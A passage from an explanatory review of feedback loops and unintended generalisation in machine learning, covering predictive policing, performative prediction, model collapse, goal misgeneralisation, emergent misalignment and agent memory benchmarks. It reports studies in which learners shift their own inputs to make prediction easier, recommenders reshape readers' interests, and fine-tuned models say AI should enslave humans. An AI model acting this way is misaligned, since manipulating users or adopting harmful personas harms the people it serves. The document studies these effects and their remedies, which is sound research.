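Suppose also that the districts have the same crime rate and that the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first new record is equally likely to come from either district. If it comes from A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next record has a 2/3 chance of coming from A. The chance that the first two new records both come from A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both come from B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. This pattern continues, so after 100 new records,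 every total for A from 0 to 100 has the same probability, 1/101. In the long run, A's share of the patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

The software never learns that the districts are identical, however many crimes enter its records. If it had started with ten records from each, A's share would settle between 29% and 71% in 95% of cases. Starting with more records doesn't help if they are already skewed. Ensign and colleagues used data from Oakland, California, in which one district had 609 recorded incidents and another had 379. If two districts with those records had the same crime rate, the first would keep getting about 62% of the patrols.

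Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates differ at all, nearly all the patrols eventually go to one district. They give the example of a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. A day in B is slightly more likely to add a ball, which makes another day in B more likely. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and with rates this close it would take far too long to matter. Leaving chance aside, if the districts started level, A's records would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times their starting size before B got 90% of the patrols. Early luck would influence the split much more than the difference in crime rates.

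Patrols concentrate in one district faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records. In simulations based on the Oakland data, each record had a 1% chance of being discarded each day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the first district, although it had only 57% of the estimated drug crime in the two districts.

Reports from residents reduce the problem, because they come in from both districts wherever the officer goes. If the software gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes, the first Oakland district gets about 60% of patrols under the paper's formula, still three points too high.

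Ensign and colleagues propose a correction in which the software discards more of the discovered crimes from places that get more patrols. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A, and both districts have a crime rate of 10%:

| District | Days of patrol | Crimes found | Share of records discarded | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 90% | 9 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10% | 9 |

The remaining records correctly show equal crime. The method is related to importance weighting, but it discards records instead of giving them less weight, in this case 82 out of 100. When the researchers applied it to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, the predictions were very noisy but stayed close to the correct split. Without it, they varied wildly from run to run.

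The correction assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere. If A and B have the same amount of crime, but officers notice 20% of offences in A and 10% in B, the corrected records will still show twice as much crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution might then fail. The correction also can't help a district that gets no patrols, because there are no patrol records to correct.

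### When predictions change outcomes

In the urn model, patrols affect the records but not the crime rate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies "performative" predictions, which change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on a case z. There are two ways in which a model can be the best one:

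- A model θ* is performatively stable if it has the lowest average error on the data that its own use produces. That is, θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ*), so retraining on these data would leave the model unchanged.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. That is, it minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ).

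The difference shows up in an example adapted from theirs. Half of a bank's applicants belong to a riskier group and half to a safer one. The model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the riskier group and 0.5 − θ for the safer group. Because the predictions affect interest rates, the actual default rates are 0.6 + 0.3θ and 0.4 − 0.3θ. Each time the bank retrains its model, it sets its predictions to the default rates it last observed, so:

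new θ = 0.1 + 0.3 × old θ

| Model | Predicted default rate, riskier group | Actual default rate, riskier group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 60% |
| After one retraining | 60% | 63% |
| After two | 63% | 63.9% |
| Stable model, θ = 0.1/0.7 | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Optimal model, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% |

The stable model's predictions are correct, just as beliefs about the chosen action are in a self-confirming equilibrium, but partly because the model raised the default rate. The optimal model overstates the difference between the groups, yet its average squared error, 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ², is lower, at 0.225 compared with 0.230 for the stable model. Overstating the difference pushes the groups' default rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. It also harms the riskier borrowers, more of whom default.

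Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the model's influence, the largest shift in the data per unit change in θ. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error function curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes as the data or the settings change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, each retraining shrinks the distance to 30% of its previous value. The stable and optimal models are also close together when the model has little influence.

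Without such a condition, there may be no stable model. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app gives it at least a 50% chance of a jam, and otherwise all use it and cause one. If the app predicts a jam, the road stays empty. After retraining on that result, the app predicts no jam, and the road jams. Its predictions therefore alternate between 100% and 0%, each with a squared error of 1. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 50%, which keeps the road empty and gives an error of 0.25.

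Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can work even when a model has a great deal of influence. Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch each video, and then promotes the videos with high predictions. If q is a video's quality and f is its predicted watch time, retraining gives:

new f = αq + β × old f

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, promotion has nine times the weight of quality, but the predictions converge to q because each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error. Removing 90% of the initial error takes about 22 retrainings. If β is above 1, the predictions grow without limit, but the site can prevent this by penalising large predictions during training. The predictions then converge to a multiple of q, so the videos are ranked in the right order.

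This depends on promotion having the same effect on every video. If two videos have a quality of 1, but β is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their predictions settle at 1 and 0.2. The site would then rate the first video five times as highly as the second only because its audience responds more to promotion. Hardt also assumes that every kind of video keeps some chance of being shown, which is the overlap condition again.

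### Making the world easier to predict

The bank's optimal model had a lower error partly because it changed its borrowers. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study when learning algorithms come to exploit such shifts. For example, suppose half of a news site's readers click on politics 90% of the time, while the other half choose equally among four topics. The best possible predictions of their clicks will be right 90% of the time for the first group and 25% for the second, or 57.5% overall. If the site drives the second group away, its accuracy rises to 90%, but its predictions are no better.

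In one of two simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make its next prediction easier.

The other test is a game that the learner plays against its own previous move:

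| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the learner half a point more now and one point less in the next round. The researchers told the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it fails the test, because it has learned to give up reward now to improve its later situation.

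Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often failed when the population was large. Learners that happen to make their own task easier get better scores, so the method copies them even if no learner plans ahead.

Some learners failed the game without any such copying. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received a reward of 0 after cooperating and −0.5 after defecting. Defecting is better by half a point in both rows of the table, but the repetition hid this by giving the learner a biased sample of the four cells.

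Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the site. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the readership typically consisted of a single type of reader. Some change was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the simulation, but among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with population-based training changed readers' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

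One attempt to prevent this, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any changes it makes benefit another learner. It mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Models trained on model output

Language models learn largely from text on the web, and other language models now write some of that text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this could lead to "model collapse", in which each generation of models loses more of the original data's variety.

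When a model trains on text written by its predecessor, it can lose rare material, mainly because of random sampling. Suppose one sentence in a million contains a rare word, and a model writes a million sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. If none does, a successor trained only on these sentences will never learn it. Common words survive, so the rarest material tends to disappear first. Errors from the model's design and training method can add to the loss.

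Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on text generated by the previous version. When they kept none of the original data, later versions predicted the original text less well and sometimes wrote things the first version never would have. When they kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new model output to everything collected so far. For a simple linear model, they could calculate the expected error exactly. If the first generation has an error of 1, the later errors are:

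| Generation | Data replaced | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

When data accumulate, the output added at generation i makes up 1/i of the total, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these contributions, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

Experiments with small language models supported this. Replacing the original data made the models worse, while accumulating data left their error the same or lower. The original data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not by people. In a model that generated pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

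Part of the later disagreement was about what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's team thought collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the accumulation study, conclude that catastrophic decline is unlikely under realistic conditions. However, they expect models to lose some rare material and say it is unclear how much.

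A stricter standard is whether models keep improving as they get more data. Recent papers discuss a result called "strong model collapse", in which they don't. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1% model-written data can be enough to stop further progress, and *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the result as an error floor that more data does not remove. The table above is consistent with this, since if all ten batches had been real, the error at generation 10 would have been a tenth of its starting value or less, not 1.55. Keeping the original data prevents the error from growing without limit, but model output is still a poor substitute for new real data.

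Hardt calculates how much new real data is needed to remove an initial error. If a tenth of each generation's training data is new and real, and the rest comes from the latest model, the error shrinks by 10% per generation. If developers also keep all the old output, it takes a thousand times as many generations to halve the error. These figures assume unlimited samples, so they exclude the random loss of rare material that worried Shumailov's team.

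The remedies also require some knowledge of where the data came from. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that they generally assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the text or has labels for it. The choice of websites matters too. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about four-fifths of the increase in pages with AI-written or AI-edited text comes from poorly connected sites at the edge of the web, and the most central sites are the least likely to have such pages. (A later section covers agents that learn from their own notes.)

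### Loops between models and users

People can change a model's future data by acting on its output. Krueger and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicted that pneumonia was less dangerous for patients with asthma. These patients did have better outcomes in the records, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the prediction to give them less care, it would have removed the reason for those outcomes.

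Recommendation systems can have the same problem when users follow their suggestions. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) find that small differences in popularity can turn into much larger differences in how often a transformer-based recommender suggests each item. For example, suppose two films have 55% and 45% of the views, and a site promotes each in proportion to the square of its share. If viewers watch whatever the site promotes, the first film's share will rise to 60%, then 69%, 83% and 96% over four rounds of retraining.

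This result is more pessimistic than Hardt's, in which retraining eventually reveals quality, because the two analyses make different assumptions. In Hardt's basic model, watch time rises in proportion to the prediction, and quality has an independent effect in every round. In the film example, promotion grows faster than popularity and quality has no effect. Real platforms could resemble either. Han and colleagues also conclude that less popular items can disappear first when platforms retrain on the choices of users who followed earlier suggestions. Their results are mathematical, so they show how this could happen but not how often it does.

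### Conventions in groups of language models

Language models can also supply each other's data during a conversation. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if their letters matched and losing them otherwise. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

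The groups nevertheless agreed on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they did so within about 15 rounds of play across the group. Larger groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. An agent that had just seen several partners choose Q had good reason to choose Q next, and that choice gave its next partner the same reason.

Some letters won much more often than others across repeated games, whereas equally attractive letters should have won about equally often. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which had shown no statistically significant preference among the ten letters on their first move. In games with only two letters, agents again started without a clear preference but tended to settle on the same letter across games. Ashery and colleagues suggest that the bias came from how the agents responded to particular histories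 of successes and failures. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would therefore miss it.

These models are now old, and agreeing on a letter of the alphabet is harmless. But an agent that joined such a group late would see every partner choose the same letter, and might count this as 24 separate pieces of evidence that the letter was better. Their agreement would be very weak evidence of that, because the agents had mostly been copying each other.

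## Why do models trained on narrow examples learn unintended rules?

Training data can be accurate and plentiful and still fit several different rules. If two rules agree on every training case, the data can't show which one the developer intended, so the learner's inductive bias decides. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and Goodman's grue emeralds are an extreme case of it. In Bayesian terms, if rules h₁ and h₂ give the training data D the same probability, then:

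P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = P(h₁) / P(h₂)

Training leaves the odds between the two rules unchanged, however many cases D contains. Importance weighting, the usual remedy for covariate shift, doesn't help, because it only reweights cases in the records, and none of those separates the rules. The developer may not notice the problem, since the model scores equally well in training with either rule.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

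In a well-known 2021 paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Only the coin gave points, 10 in all, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end.

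The agent could still avoid enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The reward was also correct, since agents earned points only for coins, but "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level.

The training levels were varied, but not in the way that mattered. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more random placement helped further. The same researchers found similar results in three maze games:

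| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the second game, nothing in the training data indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases in which it had to cross the line to reach it, so its inductive bias evidently favoured colour. In the first game, a few training cases that separated the cheese from the corner were not always enough to stop the agent from relying on location. When the researchers placed the cheese randomly within an area near the corner, the agent kept relying on location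 until that area was quite large.

Two parts of one agent can learn different rules from the same data. The CoinRun agent had a policy, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The policy had apparently learned "go right", while the critic had learned "reach the wall".

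### A formal result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this risk is general. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under all the conditions available in training. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal, and pursuing the other goal would sometimes lead to much worse results outside training. A training method that may produce any agent that is optimal in training may then produce one that pursues the other goal in new conditions.

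This shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not that it is likely. The proof assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the agents that perform equally well in training, while real training methods favour some over others. But they don't always favour the agent with the intended goal. In CoinRun, "go right" was apparently easier to learn than "go to the coin".

Friedl and colleagues apply the result to honesty. Suppose a model learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer is right about every training example, the rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would think" give identical answers during training. They differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the rules give different answers on the training data,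 but training favours the second rule because a model scores highest by reproducing the mistakes.

### Training on the worst cases

Adding training cases that distinguish the intended goal from alternatives helps, but someone has to find them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested whether a training program could find such cases automatically.

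In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Let α be the share of training levels with the cheese somewhere else, and suppose finding it earns one point. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages about 1 − α points, while one that goes to the cheese averages 1. If α is 1%, the wrong goal lowers the average by only 0.01 points, so training that stops within 0.01 points of the best score may not remove it. If the cheese is never in the corner during deployment, a mouse that goes there will score about zero.

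Minimax-regret training instead uses regret, the shortfall from the best possible score. Let G(π, Λ) be the average regret of policy π on a mixture of levels Λ. The aim is to find the policy whose regret is smallest on the mixture that is worst for it:

minimise over π: max over Λ of G(π, Λ)

One part of the training program (the "adversary") looks for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a regret of about 1 when it isn't, so the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible score on any mixture of the available levels.

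They then varied α, the share of separating levels, from 0.001% to 10% in three games, and also tried 0% and 100%. Standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, needed about 10% in the corner game and in a version of keys and chests, and about 1% in a game where the cheese was usually on a dish. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked with 1%, and some with less. The strongest method, which made new levels by editing old ones and was given the best possible score for each level, worked in all three games at every share above zero.

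These methods can fail in several ways:

- If there are no separating levels, the adversary has nothing to find. One method still worked in this situation, but only when its edits could turn an ordinary level into a separating one.
- Developers usually don't know the best possible score for a level, so practical methods use the best score the agent has ever had there. In keys and chests, the separating levels had few chests, and agents rarely scored well on them by luck. This probably made their regret look lower than it was, and the editing method did worse than standard training.
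- The agent needs the right reward in unusual levels, which a developer who had not thought about such levels might have specified wrongly.

### Emergent misalignment

A language model might learn rules about how to behave in general, so an unintended rule can affect its behaviour on subjects far from the training data. Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a fairly small set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it.

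As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time in response to similar requests. But it also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment".

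They compared these models with three kinds of control, none of which showed similar behaviour:

- models fine-tuned on secure code
- models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests
- models fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching purposes

The last control is the most informative because only the requests differed. Someone who secretly gives a user flawed code probably means harm, while someone who provides it for a lesson may be trying to help. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model's behaviour depends on the intentions the training examples seem to show.

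The effect is broad but not uniform. Insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, which made the task look more like the training data. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model with no assistant or safety training, also became misaligned after fine-tuning on the insecure code, so assistant or safety training can't be the only cause. Betley and colleagues distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful behaviour is scattered and serves no particular goal. But the problem of underdetermination is the same, because the training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user".

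### Old bird names

The unintended rule can be harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the model answers with a name used in the nineteenth century but not now. The model then often behaved as if it were living in that century, even on subjects other than birds. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In a similar experiment, fine-tuning on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

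The researchers explain this in Bayesian terms. They compare a model that always answers like a modern speaker, one that always answers like a nineteenth-century speaker, and one that answers like a nineteenth-century speaker only when asked about birds. A modern speaker would be very unlikely to use only old bird names, so the examples are strong evidence against the first model. The examples are equally likely under the other two, so a preference for the model that always answers like a nineteenth-century speaker must come from the prior.

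Some made-up numbers show how this works:

| Rule | Prior | Chance of an old name | After 208 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern throughout | 99.9% | 1% | Practically 0% |
| Nineteenth century throughout | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Nineteenth century only for birds | 0.0001% | 50% | 0.1% |

The examples favour each of the old-fashioned rules over the modern one by 50²⁰⁸ to 1, which would overcome almost any prior. But the broad and narrow old-fashioned rules fit the examples equally well, so the broad rule remains 1,000 times as likely as the narrow one, as it was at the start.

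Betley and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might have a prior that favours the broad rule. First, GPT-4.1 had probably read many texts by or about people in the nineteenth century, but none by someone who wrote as if living in that century only when naming birds. Second, the narrow rule may be more complex for the network. Other researchers, studying harmful medical advice, found that a model needed larger changes to its parameters to learn narrow misalignment than to learn broad misalignment equally well.

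This explanation came after the experiment, and Betley and colleagues say it would not have let them predict the result. It does fit the controls in the insecure-code study, though. A helpful assistant would rarely slip flaws into someone's code, but might well provide flawed code when a user asks for it for a lesson. Examples with such requests are therefore much weaker evidence against the rule "be helpful".

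### Predicting how far a behaviour will spread

More recent work tries to predict the spread of a behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice about one subject and then tested them on others. If p is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and q is the rate on another subject, they found that roughly:

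Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, and a and b depend on the pair of subjects. For example, with a = −1 and b = 0.6, rates of 50%, 84% and 98% on the training subject would correspond to rates of 16%, 34% and 59% on the other. Roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes and from different developers. When the researchers predicted each model's results from those of the other four, the typical prediction explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy, but only 67% for unsafe advice.

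Common ways of limiting what a model learns from fine-tuning hardly changed the slope b. These methods reduced the spread of the behaviour mainly by making the model learn less of it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found that misalignment usually increased as training error fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave clearly better behaviour at the same training error.

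Unsafe advice spread less to other subjects when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers of the network than when they trained only the first three. In the medical advice experiment, the slope for advice about home repairs was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. They found the same pattern for all ten pairs of subjects with unsafe advice, but not for sycophancy, which spread almost completely either way, and they do not know why.

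The model's state before fine-tuning also matters. Zhang and colleagues measured a model's internal activity as it read questions before fine-tuning. From this they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmful its answers would be after fine-tuning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that an earlier round of fine-tuning can make the effects of a later round spread more widely. Both findings fit the idea that a model's prior helps determine which rule it learns, though neither study tests this directly.

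Ideally, developers would know the result before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. Each forecaster's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased above one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly, while a purpose-built system scored 0.80.

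That system combined four pieces of information:

- how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared in other fine-tuned models
- how consistently the dataset encouraged the misbehaviour in question
- the strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour in the dataset
- how often the model already misbehaved in that way

It relied almost entirely on the third of these to interpret the dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.785 when given the same four numbers, which suggests that the prompted models had mainly lacked a good summary of the data. The forecasts concern answers to multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Removing training examples that the system flagged often improved those answers, but had no clear benefit in conversations. The system also needs a list of misbehaviours to look for, and few developers would have thought to include "acts as if it is the nineteenth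 century".

### Disputes about measurement

The 20% figure for GPT-4o depends on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers had picked the eight questions after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein instead used 240 unfinished sentences, and compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with ones fine-tuned on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs.

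A single rate also reveals little about what has changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The original eight questions were a good guide to the overall change, but among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 in at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

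Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility. This doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because their largest model had 70 billion parameters. The average change ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to almost nothing for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of the change in Ministral may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests. Qwen may have changed so little because of its unusual design, which meant that fine-tuning left much of the network unchanged. Each combination had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

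### Changing what the model learns

One simple remedy is to stop training earlier. Betley, Warncke and colleagues doubted this would work after observing a 32-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein were more optimistic. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, they found an earlier point at which the model had at least 90% of the intended skill and no statistically significant misalignment. This does not show that misalignment was absent, particularly as they used the same test to choose the stopping point.

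The line that Mukherjee and colleagues found suggests how stopping training early could limit the spread, even if it only makes the model learn less. In the example above, the rise from 84% to 98% on the training subject goes with a 25-point rise elsewhere, so the last part of training could cause much of the spread.

Another remedy is a broader training set. The Bayesian account implies that examples help most when the broad and narrow rules predict different answers. Suppose a model with the nineteenth-century rule would give a modern answer to a question about inventions 10% of the time, while one with the birds-only rule would always give one. Each modern answer in the training data would then favour the narrow rule by 10 to 1, and three such answers would cancel that rule's 1,000-to-1 disadvantage. Betley, Cocola and colleagues did not test this, and real fine-tuning is at best roughly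 Bayesian.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which misalignment appeared only if at least 75% of the training examples were insecure code. Further training on a small number of harmless examples reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a different subject. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such rapid recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length, so part of the apparent recovery may have come from a superficial feature of the data.

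Developers can also keep the unwanted examples and use inoculation prompting. They add to each training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. As in the control in which users asked for insecure code, the instruction gives the model another explanation for the behaviour. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the method reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

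How well inoculation prompting works depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions mentioning "malice" almost eliminated misalignment from training on insecure code, and that those mentioning "evil" worked less well. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that an instruction works better if it strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. Developers can therefore test many instructions without fine-tuning a model on each one. But models often refuse to follow harmful instructions, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts for emergent misalignment often failed to produce it. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

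Developers also have to know what they want to prevent. Betley, Cocola and colleagues expect that inoculation would work on their models, but think such strange generalisations would be hard to foresee in practice.

If the instruction accompanies every harmful example, the training data fit both the rule "be harmful when told to" and the rule "be harmful when the prompt looks something like this". *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes research in which misalignment returned when models were given harmless prompts that resembled the training instruction. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring it back.

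## What goes wrong when AI agents write down lessons from their own experience?

Many AI agents learn by saving text about what they have done and reading it before the next task. Unlike fine-tuning, this does not change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an assistant that spends a week debugging a large program. Without stored notes, it would have to work out the layout of the files again every Monday, and it might retry the fix that broke the program on Friday.

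### From transcript to advice

The simplest thing to keep is a transcript, which is a full record of the agent's actions and their results. Agents can also turn transcripts into reflections on what went wrong, general rules such as "rural jobs run late", or workflows, which are sequences of steps that worked. Each of these is an inductive generalisation, often from one or two cases. Evidence can disappear or change at every stage:

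- When the agent acts, the transcript covers only the actions it tried.
- When it chooses what to keep, it may throw away failed attempts, which censors the evidence.
- When it summarises, it may leave out the conditions under which something worked, or blame a failure on the wrong cause.
- When it updates its notes, a new rule may replace the observations behind it.
- When it looks things up, it usually retrieves the records most similar to the new task, and the similarity may be superficial.
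- When it reads its notes, it may ignore or misunderstand them.

### Games with hidden rules

It is hard to tell whether an agent has learned from experience if its model's training already covered the task. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on 20 text-based games designed with unfamiliar rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. Agents played five episodes of each game, or ten for each of the five hardest games, and repeated the whole process three times from scratch. In half the games, details such as the characters or layout changed between episodes while the underlying rule stayed the same.

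Li and colleagues compared eleven models in OpenCode, a program that lets a model run commands and read files. They then tested six ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next:

- The "naive" method keeps nothing.
- The "memory" method keeps full transcripts.
- Reflexion writes short lessons after each episode.
- ReasoningBank extracts reusable lessons from both successes and failures.
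- EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions, along with a small program that tracks the state of the game.
- Agent Workflow Memory keeps workflows from successful episodes only.

In the table, 100 is a reference score for each game, usually the maximum possible. "Best" is the highest score in each trial, averaged over the three trials, and "gain" is the rise in score from the first few episodes to the last few.

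| Method | Kimi K3: best | Average | Gain | Claude Opus 5: best | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing kept | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Full transcripts | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | +14.8 | 64.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | +8.3 | 60.2 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | +1.8 | 66.1 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
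| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 37.0 | +4.8 | 50.7 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

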